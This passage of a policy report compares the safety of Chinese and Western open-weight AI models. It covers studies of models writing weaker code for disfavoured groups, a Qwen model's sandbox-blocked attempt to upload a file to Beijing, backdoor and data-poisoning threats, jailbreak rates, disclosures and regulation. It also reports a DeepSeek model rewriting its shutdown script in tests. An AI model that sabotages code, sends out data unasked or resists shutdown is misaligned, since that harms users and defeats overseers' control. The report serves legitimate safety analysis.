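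CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each phrase, so the Tibet result means 68 insecure programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. It tried 120 phrases, and the most striking of that many results will usually overstate the true effect. But mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

In a separate test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a web app with a Uyghur theme. The model produced a working site with an admin page that anyone could open. The site it produced for a football fan club had less severe flaws.

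CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others. If political training had taught R1 to associate "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with something bad, those words might lower the quality of its work in general. This is a guess, because CrowdStrike had no access to DeepSeek's training. But it explains why these groups were affected better than deliberate sabotage does, since a spy would have more use for weak code in American banks than in a Uyghur community website.

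The study also covered two Western open models, but CrowdStrike reports only their baseline results, apart from noting that Western models almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong. The study therefore can't show whether other words would make a Western model's code less secure.

*What's in America's Code?*, by the US government contractor Booz Allen, reports a related effect in newer models. It compares four Chinese open models with the closed Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions said the code was for a US federal agency, three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code, by 130%, 20% and 5%. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, did not change, and Claude did not get worse. Booz Allen states that the models "did not generate backdoors".

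These percentages may be unreliable. The models refused so often that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs, and the code it did score may not be typical. The report is also inconsistent. It says the Chinese models refused every China-related task for the US government, but the highest average refusal rate in its chart is 80%. Booz Allen also has a policy aim. Its main report, Booz Allen (2026), urges American AI companies to work with the government to get American models adopted.

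*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, October 2026) reported a stricter test by Hirundo, a company that also removes censorship from Qwen models. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service for different customers, then attacked each app with ready-made exploits. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to leak users' secrets.

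Hirundo built 190 apps for each of these customers, a small sample for an effect of this size. If 95 of the Chinese contractor's apps had been hackable, a 19% increase would mean that 113 of the American contractor's were. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in sixteen. Luria also says that Hirundo was the first to locate such a weakness in a model's weights, although CrowdStrike had already tested R1's weights directly.

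Hirundo reports that the gaps disappeared after it removed the model's political alignment. Hirundo sells this service and tested its own work. If the result holds up, though, it supports CrowdStrike's explanation, because there is no obvious reason why removing the censorship would also remove a separate backdoor for sabotaging code.

Luria points out that the cause may make little difference to the customer, because an insecure app is dangerous either way. But the cause does matter for predicting what else the model might do. Someone who planted a weakness would try to hide it and would know how to exploit it, whereas an accidental weakness may turn up in ordinary testing.

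### The upload to Beijing

A different incident in October 2026 looked at first like spying. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a test in which the Canadian AI company asked one of Alibaba's newest Qwen3.8 models to write a rule for catching malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then tried to upload a file to a storage server in Beijing. Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, blocked the attempt.

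The file contained only a placeholder test string. Bot Mutiny reports that this kind of behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls in Cohere's tests, and that the model wrote a normal rule when Cohere repeated the prompt. To look for a cause, Cohere wrote the beginning of a network command and let the model finish it. At one step, the rate at which the model produced web addresses rose from 4% to 92%. Critics said this method steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs.

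*Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), by the security company Check Point, describes replaying the moment of the upload 64 times. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. A backdoor for stealing files would have to send them somewhere the thief could collect them, so these results are evidence against a simple backdoor. However, Wes notes that each replay began after the model had started the command, so the replays don't measure how often it would start one unasked.

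A more ordinary explanation is that the model picked up a habit in training. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated tasks and reward them for finishing. Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that if Alibaba's simulations regularly saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere. One of Cohere's founders said that Cohere's models had also picked up odd habits in simulators. Cohere sells models to governments and would benefit from distrust of Qwen, but it doesn't claim to know whether the behaviour was deliberate.

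### Would a Chinese developer plant one?

The argument that a Chinese open model might contain a hidden backdoor rests on motive and law. Chinese intelligence agencies would value access to foreign companies, many of which now run Chinese models. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets. A developer ordered to plant a backdoor might be unable to refuse or to warn anyone. This is a good reason to think the risk is higher for a Chinese model than for a Western one, but it doesn't show that anyone has given such an order.

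There are also strong reasons not to plant a backdoor. Proof of a deliberate one would probably destroy a developer's foreign business and damage every other Chinese AI company. Downloaded weights are a risky place to hide a backdoor, because thousands of people keep permanent copies and can test them again whenever detection improves. A spy agency could hide its work better in a hosted service, where the operator could change the model for one customer and change it back afterwards. Chinese companies use these models too, so a foreign agency that found the trigger could turn the backdoor against them.

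A developer has less to fear from discovery if a backdoor looks like an accident. If DeepSeek had deliberately made R1 write slightly worse code for certain customers, CrowdStrike might have seen much the same results, and DeepSeek could have blamed a side effect of training. But a weakness this subtle would be of limited use. It would make insecure code somewhat more common without giving a spy a reliable way in, and attackers can already hijack many agents with just an email.

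Even an honest developer can release a model with a backdoor, because outsiders can poison its training data. Western and Chinese companies both train on the public web, which anyone can add to. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, far more than 250 documents. A Chinese agency or a criminal could try to put a backdoor in an American model this way without the developer's help. Traits can also pass into a Western model through distillation.

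How seriously to take the suspicion depends on who is using the model and for what. A defence ministry is an obvious target and could reasonably reject Chinese weights without proof of a backdoor, particularly now that Western models such as Ergo come close to Chinese ones in coding. A firm that uses Kimi to sort invoices is a much less likely target. It can get more protection by blocking the agent's unnecessary network access and testing any code the model writes than by avoiding Chinese models. These measures also guard against accidental faults and work just as well with a Western model.

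## What safety testing do developers publish when they release weights?

The most thorough safety documents for open-weight models come from Western companies. OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested their own models with the refusals removed and published the results, whereas Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without publishing any results on hacking, agent hijacking or safeguards. But Western companies also differ widely. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report was ready, and *Beyond the Binary* criticised Mistral for offering a framework for moderating users' input but no further capability testing.

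Published tests help honest users choose a model and help outsiders judge whether releasing it was sensible, but they don't stop a criminal who already has the weights from misusing them.

### What six releases came with

A developer usually summarises its tests in a model card, a document that accompanies the download, and may add a longer technical report. The table shows what the developers of six open-weight models published about safety and who else tested the models.

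| Release | Refusals and other safeguards | Dangerous abilities | Outside testers | Basis for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, US) | Results published, including weaknesses | Biology and hacking tests after OpenAI trained the model for misuse | SecureBio | Adds little to the risk from existing open models |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines, US) | Results published alongside rivals' results | Hacking and weapons tests on versions trained to comply | FAR.AI and others | Comparable or stronger models already public |
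| Beam (Reflection, US) | Results of several refusal tests | Rated "Limited" in four areas | Gray Swan and Irregular | No material change compared with similar open models |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, US) | Results in the model card | Full report promised for later | Irregular, on an earlier closed version | Met Meta's own thresholds |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | None | None on hacking | CAISI and SaferAI, after the release | No safety framework published |
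| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | New safeguards described without results | Detailed hacking scores | Irregular and Anthropic, after the release | Two weeks of extra safety work |

The entries for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI's assessment and from The Next Web, which also reports that Z.ai did not answer TechCrunch's questions about the model. Both Chinese rows describe the same company, so the table shows how much these documents can differ, but not what is typical of either country.

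### The Western reports

OpenAI and Thinking Machines addressed what the model can do for someone who has removed its refusals, which is the most important question for an open release. OpenAI also published some unflattering results, including that the larger gpt-oss model was worse than the closed o4-mini at following a developer's instruction when a user tried to override it. A company can respond to a result like that by adding a filter, or by not relying on the model to protect anything important.

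OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check content against a written policy. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* recommends against using them as chatbots but reports how safely they chat, because anyone who downloads them can use them that way. To assess worst-case risks, it relies on OpenAI's earlier tests of gpt-oss. That is reasonable only if the extra training taught the models nothing dangerous, and GLM-5.3 showed that later training can add a lot to a model.

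Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* covers biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control (an AI system escaping human oversight). It also includes tests by Irregular and by Gray Swan, a company that looks for security weaknesses in AI models. Reflection rates Beam "Limited" in all four areas, meaning that, relative to comparable open-weight models, it does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threats defenders face.

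Under this definition, the rating depends on what else is available. Reflection describes Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2, which never refused in CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks. A model could help hackers as much as GLM-5.2 does and still earn a "Limited" rating, since it would add little to what they already had. The rating may be a fair reason to release Beam, but it isn't evidence that Beam is safer than its Chinese competitors.

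Some figures in such reports are also hard to interpret by themselves. Reflection says a larger "alignment teacher", a model it used in Beam's safety training, cut refusals of permissible requests by 48.7%. That could be a drop from 20% to about 10%, which customers would notice, or from 1% to about 0.5%, which they might not.

### Meta's missing report

Meta publishes long safety reports, but its reports on the Muse Spark models before October 2026 concern versions that it hosted itself. In April 2026 Meta promised that its new reports would give test results, the reasons for each deployment, and any limitations it was still working on. It also promised to explain where its evaluations had fallen short.

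Meta was fairly frank in the reports that followed. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found that the first Muse Spark probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological capability before safeguards. In June, Meta could not rule out the same rating for another version, Muse Spark Contemplating, without safeguards. It gave the model a lower rating as people would use it, through a chat interface within Meta AI. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again found "high risk" before mitigations, though not for loss of control. Meta released that version in July because "multi-layered mitigations" had lowered the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

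This reasoning doesn't apply to downloaded weights, because users can remove the mitigations. Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of the same model, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). If version 1.1 was high-risk without its mitigations, version 1.2 might well be too, unless Meta removed some of the dangerous knowledge.

On release day, Meta claimed "strong safeguards" for Muse Spark Open, referred readers to the model card for detailed results, and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". The model had met the thresholds of a framework with a different name from the one in the July report, so readers couldn't assume the thresholds were the same.

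Meta may have good reasons for its decision, perhaps having found that even a version trained for misuse would add little to what Kimi K3 already offers. But if the full report appears after the weights, nobody can use it to object before the release. Outside testing has a similar gap, since Irregular's published assessment covers only the hosted version 1.1.

### The Chinese reports

Z.ai published many results for GLM-5.2, but they were about what the model could do for customers. It claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8, but the model scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on a private software engineering test that CAISI wrote. Z.ai also supplied a special prompt for mathematics tests, and the model's scores in CAISI's testing were 5 to 10% lower without it.

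Z.ai tunes its prompts for mathematics tests, so it could also have run a basic refusal test. CAISI's cyber version of such a test had 30 requests. Cost is also unlikely to have stopped Z.ai. Its revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and was worth $65 billion by July.

GLM-5.3 came with detailed hacking scores, which are both a warning and an advertisement, since many customers want a model that finds security flaws. But the release included no results for the model's new safeguards, so readers could not tell how often it would refuse hacking requests.

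DeepSeek has published more about safeguards than Z.ai. Its September 2025 paper on R1 in the journal Nature includes a safety report with results from tests of refusals, safety in several languages and resistance to jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service. It acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could give workable plans for making explosives, and that fine-tuning could undo the model's protections.

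That is a frank account of the model's weaknesses, and readers probably learn more from it than from Mistral's framework for moderating input. But DeepSeek published the paper about eight months after it released R1's weights in January 2025. The better rating also depends on filters that people who download the model don't get. The paper was an exception even for DeepSeek, which Özcan and colleagues criticised for releasing another model without comparable tests.

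Safety results that a developer leaves out sometimes appear in another developer's report. In *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean company SK Telecom tested its own model and several others with 224 Korean attack prompts. More than three-quarters of these were conversations that built up to a harmful request over several messages. With reasoning mode off, the attacks worked 66.1% of the time against Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and 21.9% against Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

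SK Telecom's own model did best, at 12.1%. The company's staff wrote the prompts and may have trained the model against similar ones, so that figure deserves some scepticism. The company had less reason to favour one Chinese competitor over another, and the gap between the two Chinese models is larger than the gap between Qwen3.5 and SK Telecom's model. SK Telecom also published a rate of 59.4% for its own previous model. Thinking Machines' comparison of Inkling with its rivals is useful for the same reason.

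### How much developers disclose overall

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts disclosures more systematically. It records how much space each model's documentation gives to each of five kinds of technical safeguard: none, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper. Many entries are blank. None of the technical reports describes a staged release, in which access widens gradually, or methods for tracing where a model came from.

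Reports on models that generate images and video were similarly sparse. Only those for FLUX, from a German company, and Wan2.x, from China's Alibaba, mention selecting training data with safety in mind.

The count is meant to show general trends, not to rank developers. It measures how much information a document contains about a safeguard, not how well the safeguard works. One precise sentence about what a developer filtered from its data would be more useful than a whole section about its good intentions. Z.ai's plan to give security partners early access to GLM-5.3 is a partial step towards staged release, which was missing everywhere in the count.

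Where developers do report tests, readers often can't tell what the results mean. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) describes three main ways to test for misuse: running automated questions and tasks, asking experts to attack the model, and comparing how well people do a task with and without its help. Each makes different assumptions about the attacker. For example, having a virologist question the model reveals little about how much it would help a beginner, who might not know what to ask. The paper finds that developers often don't explain clearly how they ran their assessments.

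The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes an example of a clearer record. One entry lists six kinds of biology test, some run by SecureBio, and notes that the developer described how it prompted the model and how well people, including experts, did on the tests. Readers need those human scores to judge whether a model's 50% on a virology test is alarming.

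Even a careful refusal test may overstate how safe a model is after download if it grades only the final answer, wherever the developer is based. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. In some cases the model refused the request in its final answer but included the forbidden material in its written reasoning. A hosted service can hide that reasoning from its users, but people who run the weights themselves can read all of it.

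### Do Chinese companies test more than they publish?

Chinese developers almost certainly do more safety testing than they publish, since Chinese regulators require security assessments and audits whose results foreign customers rarely see. But Graham Webster, cited in The Next Web, observes that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. A model can pass a thorough check of its answers about Tiananmen without being tested on requests to build an exploit.

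Some evidence suggests that developers privately test for more serious dangers. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, so it must have measured that ability beforehand. Moonshot says it reduced the hacking data in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which suggests it at least thought about the risk before release. Neither example shows how thorough the companies' tests were.

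Z.ai published no safety results for GLM-5.2, but it probably wasn't hiding bad ones, since the model did well enough in CAISI's hijacking tests to make good publicity. Z.ai either hadn't run such tests or didn't think its customers would care. If customers don't ask for safety results, a company has little commercial reason to publish them, even good ones.

Western companies can also test more than they publish. Meta's reports on its closed models suggest that it did a good deal of testing on Muse Spark Open that it had not published by release day. If Chinese companies deserve the benefit of the doubt about private testing, so does Mistral. Private testing may improve a company's decisions, but customers can't use it to choose between models, and outsiders can't tell whether it happened.

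### What a document can do once the weights are public

Outsiders can test open models themselves, so they rely less on the developer's documents. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 without needing Z.ai's cooperation and published its findings about three weeks after the release. No outsider could do this with a closed model that its developer kept private.

Independent testing can only partly replace a developer's own, though. It takes skill and computing power, and Ubicloud says that dedicated independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". It also usually happens after release, when the weights can't be recalled. Normally, only tests by the developer, or by outsiders it invites in early, can prevent a release. *Beyond the Binary* therefore recommends basing decisions about openness on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk" instead of ideology or precedent.

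Published results also help outsiders check their own work. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which seems to be the version Z.ai offers its users. To check that compression and its own settings had not distorted the results, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, in science and mathematics. It couldn't do this for the safeguard tests because Z.ai had published no scores for them. If Z.ai disputed CAISI's findings on refusals, readers would have no earlier figure to compare them with.

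Published safety tests are most useful to a company deploying a model when they cover how the company will use it. A firm building an email assistant needs to know how often attacks hijack the model when it has access to tools, which attacks the developer tried, and which version of the model it tested. Deutscher reports that Reflection released Beam in a standard edition and several compressed ones, which run on cheaper hardware but lose some quality. Safety results for the standard edition may not hold for the compressed ones.

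Published safety results are even less likely to hold after fine-tuning. Alibaba can't test every model derived from Qwen, so a customer who picks one needs results for that particular model. Reflection's most useful contribution may therefore be the tools it released for measuring how customisation changes Beam's guardrails, since a customer can run them again after each change. Other developers could release similar tools without revealing their training data or withholding any weights.

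Detailed hacking scores can help an attacker choose a model, although attackers can also read public leaderboards or try several models. How much a developer published about a model's refusals makes no difference to someone who has removed them. This applies both to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with a careful model card, and to GLM-5.3, whose refusal rate Z.ai never published.

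## What promises and laws bind Chinese and Western developers?

Western developers have made more detailed safety promises than Chinese ones but have weakened some of them, and DeepSeek now has one of the most specific policies on releasing weights. The EU can fine the makers of powerful open models, California requires large developers to publish safety plans, and Beijing can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights. No government can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and anyone the model harms would struggle to get compensation from its developer, Chinese or Western.

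### Two similar pledges

In May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Meta, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Mistral, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, which ran the summit with South Korea, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* adds that they agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they would stay below them. They had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish their plans.

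Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A second Chinese company, 01.AI, joined in February 2025, along with Nvidia (MLex, 2025).

In December 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance, part of a government think tank, released a safety pledge signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the pledge as closely mirroring the Seoul commitments. The summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* lists commitments to safety teams, rigorous testing, data protection, secure infrastructure and more transparency.

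The large Chinese and Western developers have promised much the same things. Both pledges are voluntary, and companies on both sides have fallen short of them. Z.ai and Mistral both signed in Seoul, but two years later neither had published a full safety framework, which sets out what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous.

Chinese developers have a poor record on transparency. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result that readers could match to the model, and nine had one by launch day. But the count starts in 2021, years before the pledge, and an average of 95 releases per company must include many minor variants. It also covers no Western companies, so it can't show how much better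 they do.

### How outsiders grade the companies

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, compares Chinese and Western companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection. The table shows the eight that have released open-weight models, graded on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

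| Company | Based in | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | UK | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F |
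| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Western companies take the top three places and the last one. OpenAI and Google earned their grades largely for how they handle closed models, so the grades are a weaker guide to gpt-oss or Gemma. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

The index has other limits. It leaves out Moonshot, Amazon, Reflection and Thinking Machines, which made several of the strongest open models of late 2026. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute published only the averages, so the gap between DeepSeek and Mistral may mean little. Some indicators favour companies that deal with Western institutions, by giving credit for joining the EU's code of practice and for answering the institute's own survey. Z.ai was the only Chinese company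 to answer the survey.

The index concludes that the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. It calls deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported in December that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, but seven months later the institute was still asking for a published framework.

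The 2026 index reports that four Western developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now say they would pause only if their competitors did too. Companies can change the rules they set for themselves, and they are most likely to want to when a rule would cost them money. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that this voluntary system began to weaken before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

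### What company frameworks say about weights

Meta, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Nvidia have all published frameworks. Open-weight developers face a hard choice over whether to apply their thresholds to a model with or without its safeguards. OpenAI applied its threshold to gpt-oss without safeguards, whereas Meta's ratings for its hosted Muse Spark models counted some safeguards that a downloaded model would not include.

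Z.ai helped Concordia AI write a risk framework for open-weight models, but helping to recommend rules for developers in general does not commit Z.ai to following them. The company also delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but that decision applied only to one model, and no published threshold required it.

DeepSeek went further on December 3, 2026, when it published a 12-page policy on systemic risk. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company will approve hosted services and downloadable weights separately, so a model may be safe enough to offer on DeepSeek's website but not to release as weights. Before releasing weights, DeepSeek must test the model without the filters its own service uses. It then places the model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

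| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open model, below the best closed ones | Further risk analysis, mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the best closed models | As L2, with documented evidence of a safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

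TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model's overall benchmark ranking won't decide its tier. Rating each risk separately is sensible because a model can be mediocre in general and still be better at hacking than any other available model.

But the tiers leave a lot to judgement. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the best closed models at finding software flaws but far behind them at building browser exploits. Under DeepSeek's policy, the first result would put such a model in L3 and the second in L2. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, so its staff would have to decide which result counts.

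A model's tier also depends on what competitors have released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 90. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If an American company then releases an open model that scores 70, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1, and DeepSeek can release it under the standard procedure. A strong Western release could therefore loosen the limits on a Chinese model, which complicates the argument that such releases make the world safer.

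Outsiders will find it hard to check whether DeepSeek follows the policy. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own management, security, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when needed. DeepSeek promises to keep the people who evaluate models independent of those who release them, and to explain each release in the model card, but it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. Liu adds that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

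About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model, which tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. The difference illustrates why DeepSeek was right to require tests without filters, but a December policy can't show how the company will act on such a result.

### What Chinese law covers

China has no single AI law. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists separate laws and rules on cybersecurity, data, personal information, recommendation algorithms and synthetic content. Graham Webster sees the registration rules for public AI services as aimed mainly at political content and social stability. These rules apply only inside China, so they don't cover a copy of Qwen on a foreign server.

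Chinese officials are paying more attention to other dangers, mostly by issuing guidance. The 2025 version of China's national AI safety governance framework already covered loss of control and help with weapons, and a standards committee issued version 3.0 in September 2026. That month, Wagner and Lindblad reported in *AI Safety in China* that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark but mentions only data leaks and false answers as concerns.

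Binding rules may follow. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 address AI and expand enforcement, according to Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime*. In November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The government can move quickly. It published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025, finalised them in April and put them into effect in July, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). A general AI law is less advanced, although several groups of legal scholars have proposed drafts.

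The rules most relevant to open weights concern exports. In October 2026 Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that overseas use of a Chinese model through an app or programming interface would be exempt, while transferring the technology or deploying it on foreign servers would face more oversight. Days later, an account affiliated with state television said that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

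This is almost the reverse of how Western governments treat Chinese models. Several have blocked DeepSeek's app on official devices because of where it sends data, while Beijing lets foreigners use the app but wants more say over the weights. Beijing's reasons may have little to do with safety, since export controls can also protect valuable technology from rivals.

### What European and American law covers

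The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The duties began in August 2025, and the EU gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, according to *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026). A developer that publishes weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the Act's technical documentation requirements, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

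This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test for serious risks and reduce them, secure the models and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters (those it uses for any one token) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A model with 50 billion active parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens, so some of the much larger open models of late 2026 are probably above it.

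The Act can therefore require a careful release, and the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. Hosts in Europe would have to comply, but copies on private machines would keep working. The Act also does little about people who remove safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Mistral ranks last in the safety index, so being based in a strictly regulated region doesn't guarantee good safety practice.

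In the US, the main duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law counts giving others a model to copy or modify as deployment, so it covers open weights. SB 53's duties overlap with Europe's, and METR (2025) draws on both to set out what a framework should contain.

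However, most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amazon and Meta are well above that threshold, but Z.ai's 2025 revenue was far below it, and American startups such as Reflection may be below it too. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, a very small sum for Meta. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and was due to start in 2027. Both laws mostly require developers to make and disclose plans, and neither requires a company to get a government licence before publishing weights.

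The White House reviews advanced models, but its programme apparently excludes those with open weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a startup association. The exclusion seems to apply to both Kimi and Muse Spark Open, so the programme gives the American model no safety advantage.

MacCarthy wants the review to include open models and to ban any that fail. The usual objection is that criminals would download a banned model anyway, but MacCarthy replies that they would still need somewhere to get it, such as Hugging Face, or somewhere to run it, such as Amazon's cloud, and that US law can reach both. This is more convincing for large models than for small ones, because few criminals own hardware that can run a three-trillion-parameter model, while many own a graphics card that can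 run Muse Glimmer. A ban also wouldn't cover servers abroad, which is why MacCarthy thinks it would require cooperation with China.

In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds, according to the 2026 safety index. Anthropic could comply by switching off its own servers because the model was closed. If it had published the weights, the order could not have stopped people from running copies they had already downloaded.

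### Could Beijing be stricter than Western companies?

Western companies have weakened their own promises, so state control might limit Chinese developers more effectively than those promises limit Western ones. Webster writes in Tech Policy Press that the Chinese government "certainly has the ability" to stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. In a July 2026 speech endorsing openness, Xi Jinping also called for better measures against loss of control. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the October export proposal as Beijing showing that it can shut off the outflow, though it isn't doing so now.

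A change in Chinese policy is quite possible. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China might decide, as the US had, that models with advanced hacking and biological abilities are too dangerous to release. If it did, the limit could apply to every Chinese developer at once, including those with no framework of their own, whereas a Western company's promise covers only that company.

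So far, though, the power has not produced visible limits. Webster infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Developers later released the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Webster thinks officials are probably confident that surveillance would stop dissidents at home from using open models to organise, and that open releases win China attention and customers. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt a crackdown.

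Foreigners would benefit from such a crackdown, because a model that could damage Chinese networks could damage theirs. But officials might tolerate a model that mostly endangered other countries, or withhold one that was harmless but valuable, and they wouldn't have to explain their decision. A foreign company that depends on Chinese models could lose access to new ones for reasons unrelated to safety. The state's power over developers is also the main reason people suspect backdoors in Chinese models.

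### Who pays when a model causes harm?

Someone harmed by a developer's own chatbot has an identifiable company to sue. The 2026 safety index mentions that a growing number of wrongful-death suits in the US, against companies including OpenAI and Google, allege that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. China's top court issued guidelines in September 2026 under which AI service providers can also be liable if they don't act in time after someone tells them that their system has produced content infringing a person's rights, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). Users who deliberately provoke such content can also be liable.

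That rule is much easier to apply to a hosted service, whose operator can block the content, than to downloaded weights, whether from Moonshot or Meta.

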